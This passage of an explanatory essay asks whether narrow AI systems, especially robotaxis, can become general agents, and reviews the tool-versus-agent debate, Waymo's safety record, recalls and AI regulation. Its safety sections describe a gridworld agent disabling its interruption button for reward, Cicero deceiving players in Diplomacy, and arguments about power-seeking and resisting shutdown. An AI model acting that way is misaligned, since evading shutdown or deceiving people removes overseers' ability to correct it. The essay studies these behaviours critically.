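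Distillation gives a better reason to expect the car to be narrow. The student is trained to match the teacher's outputs on driving scenes, so training rewards only knowledge that affects those outputs, which knowledge of contract law does not. Fire affects the car's path, so the student should learn to keep away from burning vehicles, but it could do this without learning how fires start or what insurers say about them. The student is also smaller than the teacher, so it has less room for knowledge that its training doesn't reward.

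How narrow a distilled driving model is depends on how the student network starts. In Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiment with Korean, a hidden skill survived distillation only in a network that had once learned it. A driving student that starts with random weights should therefore be nearly as narrow as a network trained only on driving data. A student that starts as a small version of Gemini might drive identically but still have a lot of hidden general knowledge.

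The same uncertainty applies to the teacher. Waymo's phrase "Trained using Gemini" could mean that the vision-language model began as a copy of Gemini or that it was trained on Gemini's answers. A copy seems more likely, since Waymo also says it fine-tuned the model on driving. If so, the model most easily turned into a general agent is in Waymo's data centre rather than in its cars.

### What a general agent would need

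To act as a general agent, a driving system would need competence in other domains, either by keeping more of its teacher model's knowledge or by relearning it. It would need outputs that have effects outside traffic, such as text or commands to other software. It would also have to accept goals other than a destination and retain a record of its activity for hours or days. EMMA used four video frames, and most manoeuvres need only a few seconds of memory.

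Developers have good reason to give self-driving cars more general knowledge, because a car needs a fair amount of it to understand police officers' gestures and read temporary signs. But driving gives them no reason to train a network to send emails or manage a bank account. Someone would have to add those outputs on purpose and train the network to use them.

Connecting the car to a model that is already general would be much easier. Tesla offers Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI, in its cars, and drivers can ask it to set a destination. The combined system can discuss contract law and then drive someone to a solicitor, although the driving network has learned nothing new. If the chatbot could also choose destinations without being asked, the car would in effect be one of a general agent's tools.

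### What the companies haven't disclosed

The judgement about Waymo's cars rests mostly on how distillation usually works, because the company has published very little about the models inside them. It hasn't given their size or initial weights. Their structure mirrors the large model's, so they may well contain a small vision-language model. Waymo doesn't say whether that part can still produce text or whether anyone has tested it on subjects other than driving.

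Less is public about Tesla's network. The company hasn't said which internet videos it used, what the encoder had to predict about them, or whether any text came with them. These details matter because an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of a video would learn mostly how things look and move, while one trained to match videos with captions would also learn some language.

A fairly simple experiment would settle much of this. Researchers could train an onboard driving network to describe pictures or answer questions in English, and compare it with a new network of the same size. If both needed about the same amount of data, the driving network's knowledge would be as narrow as its outputs. If the driving network learned much faster, it would have broader knowledge than its outputs show. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published such a test or released an onboard model that outsiders could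 use for one. Alpamayo is available to download, but it is a teacher model, and carmakers' smaller student models could give quite different results.

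## Does competition turn narrow tools into general agents?

A self-driving car doesn't need to send emails, but competition might give its maker a reason to add such abilities. If rivals earn more from systems that act without supervision or do many kinds of work, a company that keeps its own system limited may lose customers. This pressure could make systems more autonomous, more general or both. Most of the published debate is about autonomy. Its participants largely assumed that the systems would be general, and argued about whether they would stay tools rather than become agents.

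### Tools that leave the acting to people

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It criticised a research group that expected general AI to be an agent with goals of its own. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ask for another or ignore it. He described tools and agents as programs that start in the same way:

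1. Calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data.
2. If the program is a tool, describe that action, its likely results and the alternatives. If it is an agent, carry out the action.

Most software keeps calculation and execution separate, so Karnofsky argued that programmers could leave out execution even in a generally intelligent system. He expected such a system to be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. *Tools versus agents*, a short post about his proposal, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It might produce two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. A person who reads both can reject the first, whereas an agent might carry it out.

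But if programmers can easily leave out the execution, someone else can easily add it, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Programs involve people only when their advice is worth the effort of getting it. He added that AI programmers were more interested in building self-driving cars than "just" Google Maps.

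Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a powerful tool's answers. If Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full reason would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could tell from reading the sequence how the protein would fold. Requiring the system to explain itself creates another problem, because it must then predict what the user will believe and tailor its explanation accordingly. If its measure of success is how happy the user ends up, it might do best by persuading the user to take drugs.

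People can sometimes check an answer without understanding how the system found it. A laboratory can test whether a protein works, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician has read. Human approval is a good safeguard when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, but a poor one for a business plan whose results will take five years to appear.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

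In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared four forms a very capable AI might take. The delivery company in this table is an added example.

| Form | What it does | In a delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | Says which route will be fastest tomorrow |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Delivers one parcel |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own towards broad, long-term aims | Runs the company |
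| Tool | Is not designed to pursue goals | Displays routes and their costs |

A robotaxi is a narrow genie, because it drives to the address it receives and then waits for another passenger. Narrow oracles with superhuman ability are common too. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives pocket calculators as an example. It also reports Bostrom's view that anyone who could make a good general oracle could probably make a generally capable AI of another form. If so, a company whose general AI only answers questions may not be far behind one that sells agents.

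Bostrom worried that even a tool could be dangerous if it searched widely enough for solutions. Some plans that score well might harm people, even if nobody gave the software a harmful goal. Narrowing the search would reduce this danger but also make the tool less useful.

### Why customers might prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete tools. The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limit on how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster.

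Suppose that software takes 10 minutes to assess an insurance claim, and a person then takes 10 minutes to check the result.

| Software | Time with the check | Time without the check | Speed-up from removing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.1 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 101 times |

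As long as the person checks every claim, better software cannot make the process more than twice as fast. The company therefore gains more by removing the person as the software improves. Gwern concludes that a company may accept a system that is worse in some respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

The calculation measures the delay on each claim, not the number of claims the company can handle. The company can raise that number by paying for more checkers. It can also check only the large claims or a random sample, which keeps some supervision without delaying every claim.

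People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including stray mouse clicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

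Gwern's aviation example is weaker. Human error causes most airline accidents, so Gwern doubts that pilots who supervise an autopilot make flying safer overall. But accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved. Removing people can also be expensive. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because faulty software placed orders faster than staff could work out what was wrong.

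Gwern's broadest economic claim is that people want results rather than advice. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, preferably without driving. Robotaxis now offer such trips, although Google Maps is still popular with people who drive themselves. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

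In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes how far that pressure extends. He expects people to hand over decisions where speed is vital, as in missile defence or financial trading, but argues that strategic decisions allow more time. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one from a list. People can even approve a plan in advance that includes very fast responses. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop but allows for an immediate counterstrike.

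Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that companies seeking efficiency may remove even their chief executives. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice only slows decisions and has to be paid. The company might then give the AI an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

Drexler may be right that chief executives will formally retain control, since they have reason to keep their jobs. But someone who approves every suggestion isn't really making decisions. Gwern describes signs that approval by the operators of American military drones was becoming a formality under the pressure of work.

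### Why agents might learn better

The other half of Gwern's argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. Suppose engineers want to find the speed at which a car starts to skid on a certain bend. They know it is between 0 and 128 km/h, and each test shows only whether the car skidded. To find the speed to within 1 km/h, they will need roughly 250 tests if they choose speeds at random, but only seven if they always test the middle of the remaining range, because each test then halves the range.

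In general, the number of tests needed to reach a margin of error ε grows in proportion to 1/ε when the speeds are random, but only to log(1/ε) when each choice depends on earlier results. The advantage is rarely this large in real problems, but a system that can choose its own data can still concentrate on what it doesn't yet know, while a fixed dataset mostly repeats common cases.

Data from experts also lacks examples of how to recover from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. The taxi-route models in Vafa and colleagues' experiment had this problem. AlphaGo overcame it by playing against itself. According to Gwern, it reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and self-play then made it superhuman by taking it into positions that had never appeared in human games.

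These examples suggest that agency is useful during training, but a finished product doesn't need to keep it. Drexler points out that learning and acting are separate in standard reinforcement learning. The training algorithm changes the network but takes no actions, and the finished network acts without learning. Engineers likewise train a new self-driving model on experience from the whole fleet, test it, and send every car the same update. Similarly, a company can train a chess program through millions of games and sell it as a tool that only suggests moves.

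Gwern also uses "action" broadly, counting a network as acting when it looks more closely at the blurred part of a picture or spends longer on a hard question. Such choices can make a system more intelligent without letting it do anything in the world, so a tool can make them too.

Gwern's shortest argument, which is close to a proof, is that an agent can imitate any tool by choosing to do nothing except answer questions. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

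The same reasoning would show that the best possible general system is at least as good as the best possible narrow one, since it could limit itself to the narrow task. But companies choose between systems they can afford to build, run and insure, and a cheap narrow system may be better value than a general agent that could in principle do the same task.

### Could many narrow services replace a general agent?

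Drexler proposed an alternative to the general agent, which he called comprehensive AI services. His argument can be written in four steps:

1. Customers value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem.
2. No single service needs every skill.
3. Developing a new service is also a service, and AI can do more and more of it.
4. A growing collection of services could therefore do everything that a general agent could, which leaves little practical reason to build the agent.

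The last step is partly true by definition. Drexler says "comprehensive" is meant to cover as much as "general", so a collection of services that can't do something isn't comprehensive yet. The argument therefore depends on whether separate services would be as good and as cheap as one general system.

Drexler has several reasons to think so. Engineers can test each service separately, reuse it elsewhere, and use one service to check another's work for faults. Making a system better at a limited task also tends to remove whatever the task doesn't need, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers.

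Ngo doubts that people can divide every task in this way. To write his response to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to split that work between services. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If a hundred services all need those abilities, it may be cheaper to build them once in a single system. He argues that weaker services would be easier to make safe but harder to combine into something competitive.

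On this point, the market mostly supports Ngo's view. Companies sell the same language model to translators, programmers and lawyers instead of training a separate one for each. Other features of today's models fit Drexler's account better. Developers train them centrally, release them in versions and run copies on request, and a model's adjustable values don't usually change in response to the jobs it does.

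### When services act together

A collection of services meant to replace a general agent may also become one. Suppose an online shop uses four AI services to set prices, write adverts, order stock and answer customers. Each does one job and stops. The owner then adds a system to coordinate them and tells it to increase profits over the next year. The coordinator has to plan months ahead, decide which service to use and react to the results. The shop's software now chooses actions in several domains to pursue a goal, which makes it a fairly general agent, even though none of the four services has changed.

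This small-business case illustrates Ngo's objection. He expects that any system able to coordinate many services on unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and training on very long tasks. If that system pursued a goal, it could use all the services to achieve it.

Drexler argues that a group of systems doesn't automatically behave like a single agent, because its members can compete and a customer can ask one to criticise another's proposal. This is a good answer when the services belong to rivals or report to different people, but not for the shop, where one coordinator gives all the orders. The owner could also divide the coordinator's job, with one service to propose plans, another to estimate their risks and a person to approve them. This would bring back the delay and expense that the coordinator was meant to remove.

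Drexler argues that businesses won't need general agents, but he thinks someone will probably build one unless others prevent it, because advanced services would make building one easier. He also acknowledges that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Generality without agency

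In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a general system that only explains and predicts. One part, a world model, generates theories to explain the available data, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty. The system should also treat a statement in its training data as something that someone said, which may or may not be true.

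One intended use is as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the system estimates the probability of harm by averaging over its theories:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Here, a is the action, D is the data, and T is a theory. Suppose an agent wants to restart a factory's cooling pump.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
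|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is fine | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| A sensor is faulty | 15% | 2% | 0.30% |
| The pump is about to fail | 5% | 60% | 3.00% |
| **Total** | | | **3.38%** |

If the factory allows at most a 1% risk, the guardrail blocks the restart. A system that considered only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and allow the restart.

Most real questions have far too many possible theories to add up like this, so Bengio and colleagues want to train neural networks to approximate the sum. The approximation has to be good even for unlikely theories, because just one of them can account for most of the danger, as the failing pump does here. In June 2025 Bengio started LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million from donors, to develop the idea.

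The older objections to tools also apply to Scientist AI. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best serve a goal and carrying out each answer. Gwern would expect Scientist AI to learn more slowly than a system that runs its own experiments. Karnofsky partly answered the objection about slower learning in 2012, arguing that a tool can recommend what data to collect and explain why, and people can decide whether to collect it.

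Scientist AI has a better chance in the market as a guardrail, because companies could use it alongside the agents their customers want. An automatic check would also be much faster than a human one. But a guardrail that often blocked harmless actions would cost companies money, and they would be tempted to raise the level of risk it permits.

### What companies sell in 2026

General agents are now consumer products. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, and Fortune reported in December that subscribers paying $20 a month could use them. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, all without waiting for a request. Meta sells a rival called Muse. In October the news outlet CNA reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and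 a half. The number of accounts doesn't show how much people let these agents do.

Agents have also become much better at paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still falls short on most projects, so a client has good reason to check its work before using it.

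These products support the economic half of Gwern's argument. Karnofsky was right that a very general system could start out as a tool. The early chatbots were general tools, but companies turned them into agents within a few years. This is evidence only about autonomy. The models behind Dots and Muse were general before they were agents, so they don't show a narrow system becoming general.

When companies want a narrow product to do more, they often connect it to a general model and leave the original system largely unchanged. For example, Google has added its Gemini chatbot to Google Maps, and Tesla has put Grok in its cars.

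### Where specialised systems still lead

General models are also starting to do scientific work that specialised models used to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. But specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the general model didn't replace them.

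In chess, specialised programs are still far ahead of language models. The free program Stockfish examines millions of positions per second, while a language model takes much longer to consider a single move. Chess programs can also keep improving through self-play, as AlphaZero did.

Weather forecasting favours specialists for different reasons. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from 39 years of weather records and can produce a ten-day forecast for the whole world in under a minute. Its input is a set of measurements, such as temperature and wind, for more than a million points around the globe. Writing these out as text for a language model would be slow and wasteful. Developers can also compare each forecast with the weather that followed, which gives them a huge number of marked examples.

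A specialist model therefore has the advantage when customers need the same job done millions of times, the data has an unusual format, and speed or running cost matters. Driving meets all these conditions, which is one reason Waymo distils its large model into a smaller one for the car. General models do best when the work changes from day to day or combines several subjects, as it does for an office assistant.

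Specialised systems can survive in this market alongside general agents. An agent that needs a chess move can run Stockfish, and one that needs a forecast can look it up. If a Dot has access to its user's taxi account, it could order a robotaxi. The taxi company has a good commercial reason to accept the booking, but no commercial reason to teach its cars to make bookings.

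## Is a system safe because it is narrow?

Premise 4 of the first speaker's argument is that only a system competent in many domains can be dangerous in the way people fear from general AI. Even if that is true, a system needs only one skill to cause other kinds of harm. A taxi that can only drive can still hit a pedestrian, and a program that knows only chemistry can still propose a poison.

### Why taking control needs many skills

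People who fear general AI mostly fear losing control of it. A system pursuing some goal might prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't reach the goal if it were off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes that such a system would have to make plans and act on them, understand how power over people would help it, and outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion and military strategy.

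This leads to an argument that narrow systems can't escape human control:

1. To seize power or resist shutdown, a system must understand how people could stop it and have some means of preventing them, such as money, computers or allies.
2. Understanding this and getting the means takes skill in several domains.
3. A system that can only drive has skill in one.
4. So it can neither seize power nor resist shutdown.

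The argument that narrow systems are safe is convincing when the risk is that a system will seize power. A network trained only on road data has no information about its owner's bank account or the engineer who will replace its software, so it can't make plans about either.

Narrowness offers less protection against a system avoiding shutdown, which sometimes takes only a single action. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated agents to reach a goal on a small grid, where a mechanism sometimes stopped them on the way. Pressing a button on the grid disabled that mechanism. The agents could only move around the grid and had no concept of a switch, but one trained with a standard learning algorithm made a detour to press the button because it then collected more reward.

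Premise 2 therefore fails when a system's domain includes the means of stopping it. A Waymo car's domain includes a police officer standing in the road, though not a command from Waymo's servers. If training rewarded a car too heavily for finishing its journeys, the car might learn to drive around people who try to stop it.

The argument also assumes that the system works alone, but a person or another AI can supply the skills it lacks. A general agent with access to a taxi company's control software could block a city's bridges with cars, even though the cars had learned nothing new. Aguirre's account, in which danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, is therefore best applied to the whole connected system rather than to each part separately.

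A narrow system with a lot of autonomy can also be hard to switch off, even if it does not resist. If a city depended on robotaxis to get patients to hospital, officials who found a serious fault would still hesitate to stop the fleet.

### How safely does a narrow system drive?

Waymo has the best evidence that a narrow system can do a dangerous job well. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

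| | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| **All five** | **0.67** | **3.77** | **−82%** |

The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of distance driven in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and leaves out freeways.

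Waymo also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries and still finds a 95% reduction, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

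Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study found broadly similar ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports on its study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did 4% worse than people, though on little data.

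The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so their collisions have fewer people to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if they drive no better. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

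Even so, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are considerably safer than human drivers on city streets. It doesn't show whether they are safer on freeways, where Waymo began offering rides in California only in November 2025.

### The freeway ban

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which Waymo's cars passed signs closing a ramp and drove into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo found that its software either hadn't recognised the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall consisted of a software update, which every car had by June 29.

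*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The car probably failed to recognize what the patrol cars were doing, and nothing suggests that it had learned to avoid being stopped.

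California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every other market. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The second concerns intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked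 its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on November 6.

None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, but they show that a system can be excellent at most of a narrow task and fail repeatedly at a part of it that most people find easy. They don't show that Waymo is worse than people on freeways, because nobody has published a comparable rate for human drivers, who also enter construction zones and sometimes kill workers there.

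### When people give a narrow system a harmful aim

Narrow systems can cause harm by failing, as a car might in a construction zone, but they can also cause harm by performing a harmful task well. Fabio Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They worked at a small American company whose software proposes potential medicines and normally rejects molecules it predicts to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they made the software favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons.

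The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and some of the predictions may have been wrong. Someone who wanted a weapon would still have to produce a substance and disperse it, which is difficult and dangerous. The software had no broad knowledge or autonomy, but this narrowness offered no protection because the people using it supplied the aim.

A survey by Epoch AI in early 2025 found that only about 3% of more than 360 biological AI models had any safeguards. One safeguard is to filter the training data, as Evo 2's developers did for their DNA model, but further training can restore some of what the filtering removed. The large AI companies can refuse requests and ban users because they run their chatbots on their own computers, but academic groups often publish specialised models for anyone to run and can't withdraw them afterwards.

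Much therefore depends on the companies that make DNA to order, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed many versions of harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers on an update, which closed most of the gap. Screening works whichever model someone used, but only if suppliers do it.

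### Cicero and deception in a board game

A program that plays only one game may have learned deception, which is often listed among the dangers of general AI. Meta introduced Cicero in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Its developers took a language model trained on internet text, trained it further on records of human games, and tied its messages to the moves it was planning at the time. They described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful".

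In *AI deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues reviewed the published games and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack.

Meta's researchers had said that Cicero never backstabs intentionally, since its messages match its current plans, though those plans may later change. A change of plan would explain many broken promises, but it fits this case poorly, because Cicero had made the agreement with Germany first.

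Part of the dispute is over what counts as deception. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some aim other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions. By that definition, their examples are fairly persuasive. But deception doesn't seem to be why Cicero won. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and found that Cicero outplayed people through strategy and was rather poor at deceiving and persuading them.

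Meta also replied that it had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. That is a good reason not to expect Cicero to mislead voters, but it is less reassuring about future narrow systems built to negotiate. A program that bargains over rents or salaries could also do better by misleading people, and its makers would have to deliberately prevent that.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, whereas cars with the same software can all make the same one. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a certain road sign. On average one of them will, and the chance that ten or more will is below one in a million. Then suppose 1,000 cars share one program, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes every car misread the sign. The average is still one car, but if the fault exists, all 1,000 will misread it. An average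 crash rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases until the fault appears.

Real fleets are somewhere in between, because each car sees the road from its own position. The seven Waymos that entered the same kind of closure on May 18 are a mild example.

The outage in Wuhan on March 31, 2026 was much larger. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped where they were, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to the centralised cloud systems that all the cars depend on. After the outage, China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

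Cars in a fleet can also fail together because something outside the fleet changes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Requesting confirmation had worked well in smaller power cuts. Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, two specialists in automated vehicle safety, argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that operators should have to get further permits as their fleets grow.

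An intruder could cause such a failure deliberately. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles because they all had the same weakness. The drivers of those vehicles could at least try to brake, which a passenger could not do in a robotaxi without pedals.

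A shared program also lets a company correct every car with one update. Waymo fixed how its whole fleet handled hand signals before it filed the recall. But an update can introduce a new fault in every car, so careful companies try it on a few cars first.

### What narrowness does for testing

Narrow systems are easier to test than general ones. Engineers can write down what a car should do at a red light and simulate that situation a million times. They can count crashes without knowing what caused them. And since the car can only steer, brake and accelerate, separate software can check each path before the car follows it. A chatbot might be asked about anything, so nobody can write a comparable list of what it should do.

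Even with a clear measure, rare failures take a great deal of driving to rule out. If a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of failure, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below

$$R_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Waymo's entire record is about that long, but it combines many versions of the software. The calculation also assumes that future roads will resemble past ones, so a company that expands onto freeways needs new evidence.

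Narrowness also makes a system easier to restrict. California's regulator could link the problem to one kind of road and ban Waymo from it, while half a million rides a week continued elsewhere.

But the freeway incidents exposed gaps in all three kinds of check. Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones, and its cars entered them again within months. Road closures vary too much for any list of tests to include them all. A crew may use signs, cones or a row of patrol cars, and arrange them differently each night.

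There were no collisions, so the injury statistics counted every trip through a construction zone as safe miles and didn't show the problem. The DMV acted because it was looking at how often the cars entered closed lanes, which Waymo's public comparison with human drivers doesn't include.

The cars could only drive, but that did not help either. Each car steered and accelerated normally in a lane it should not have been in. A closed lane is often empty, so software that checks a path only for obstacles could approve it even when a road crew is working around the next bend.

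## Can the law separate narrow AI from general AI?

California could bar Waymo from freeways without deciding whether its cars are narrow AI, because traffic rules concern only how a vehicle drives. A law that restricts general AI but not narrow AI needs a test to tell them apart. Researchers haven't agreed on a scientific measure of generality, so lawmakers use properties that officials can check more easily, mainly how much computing went into a model, what data it learned from, what it can output, and whether it has particular dangerous abilities.

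A large chatbot tends to score high on all of these properties. A driving system built from a general model may have only some of them, so different laws can classify it differently.

### The EU's test

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or development before they are put on the market.

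No official can measure "significant generality" directly, so the Commission published a rule of thumb in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²³ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications.
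- It can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

The second condition reflects the Commission's view that models that produce language can usually do a wider range of tasks than others. The guidelines also exclude models limited to a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, modelling the weather or playing games, however much computing power their training used. The exclusion matters most for transcription models, because they produce text. A model that doesn't meet one of the conditions can still count if it is unusually general.

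The Act allows general-purpose models, but their makers must document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its maker must also test for serious dangers and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2, 2026.

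### California's test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers of "frontier" models, which are foundation models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

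The first property concerns the scope of the data, which makes SB 53 the law closest to the first speaker's thinking. The second depends on the designers' intent, so a company could adapt a very general model to one job and argue that the result was no longer designed for generality, even if it kept most of the original model's knowledge.

### Aguirre's caps, tiers and liability

The EU and California regulate general models but let companies build them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes stopping the most powerful ones with a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training any model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The second limit is roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so no car's computer would come near it.

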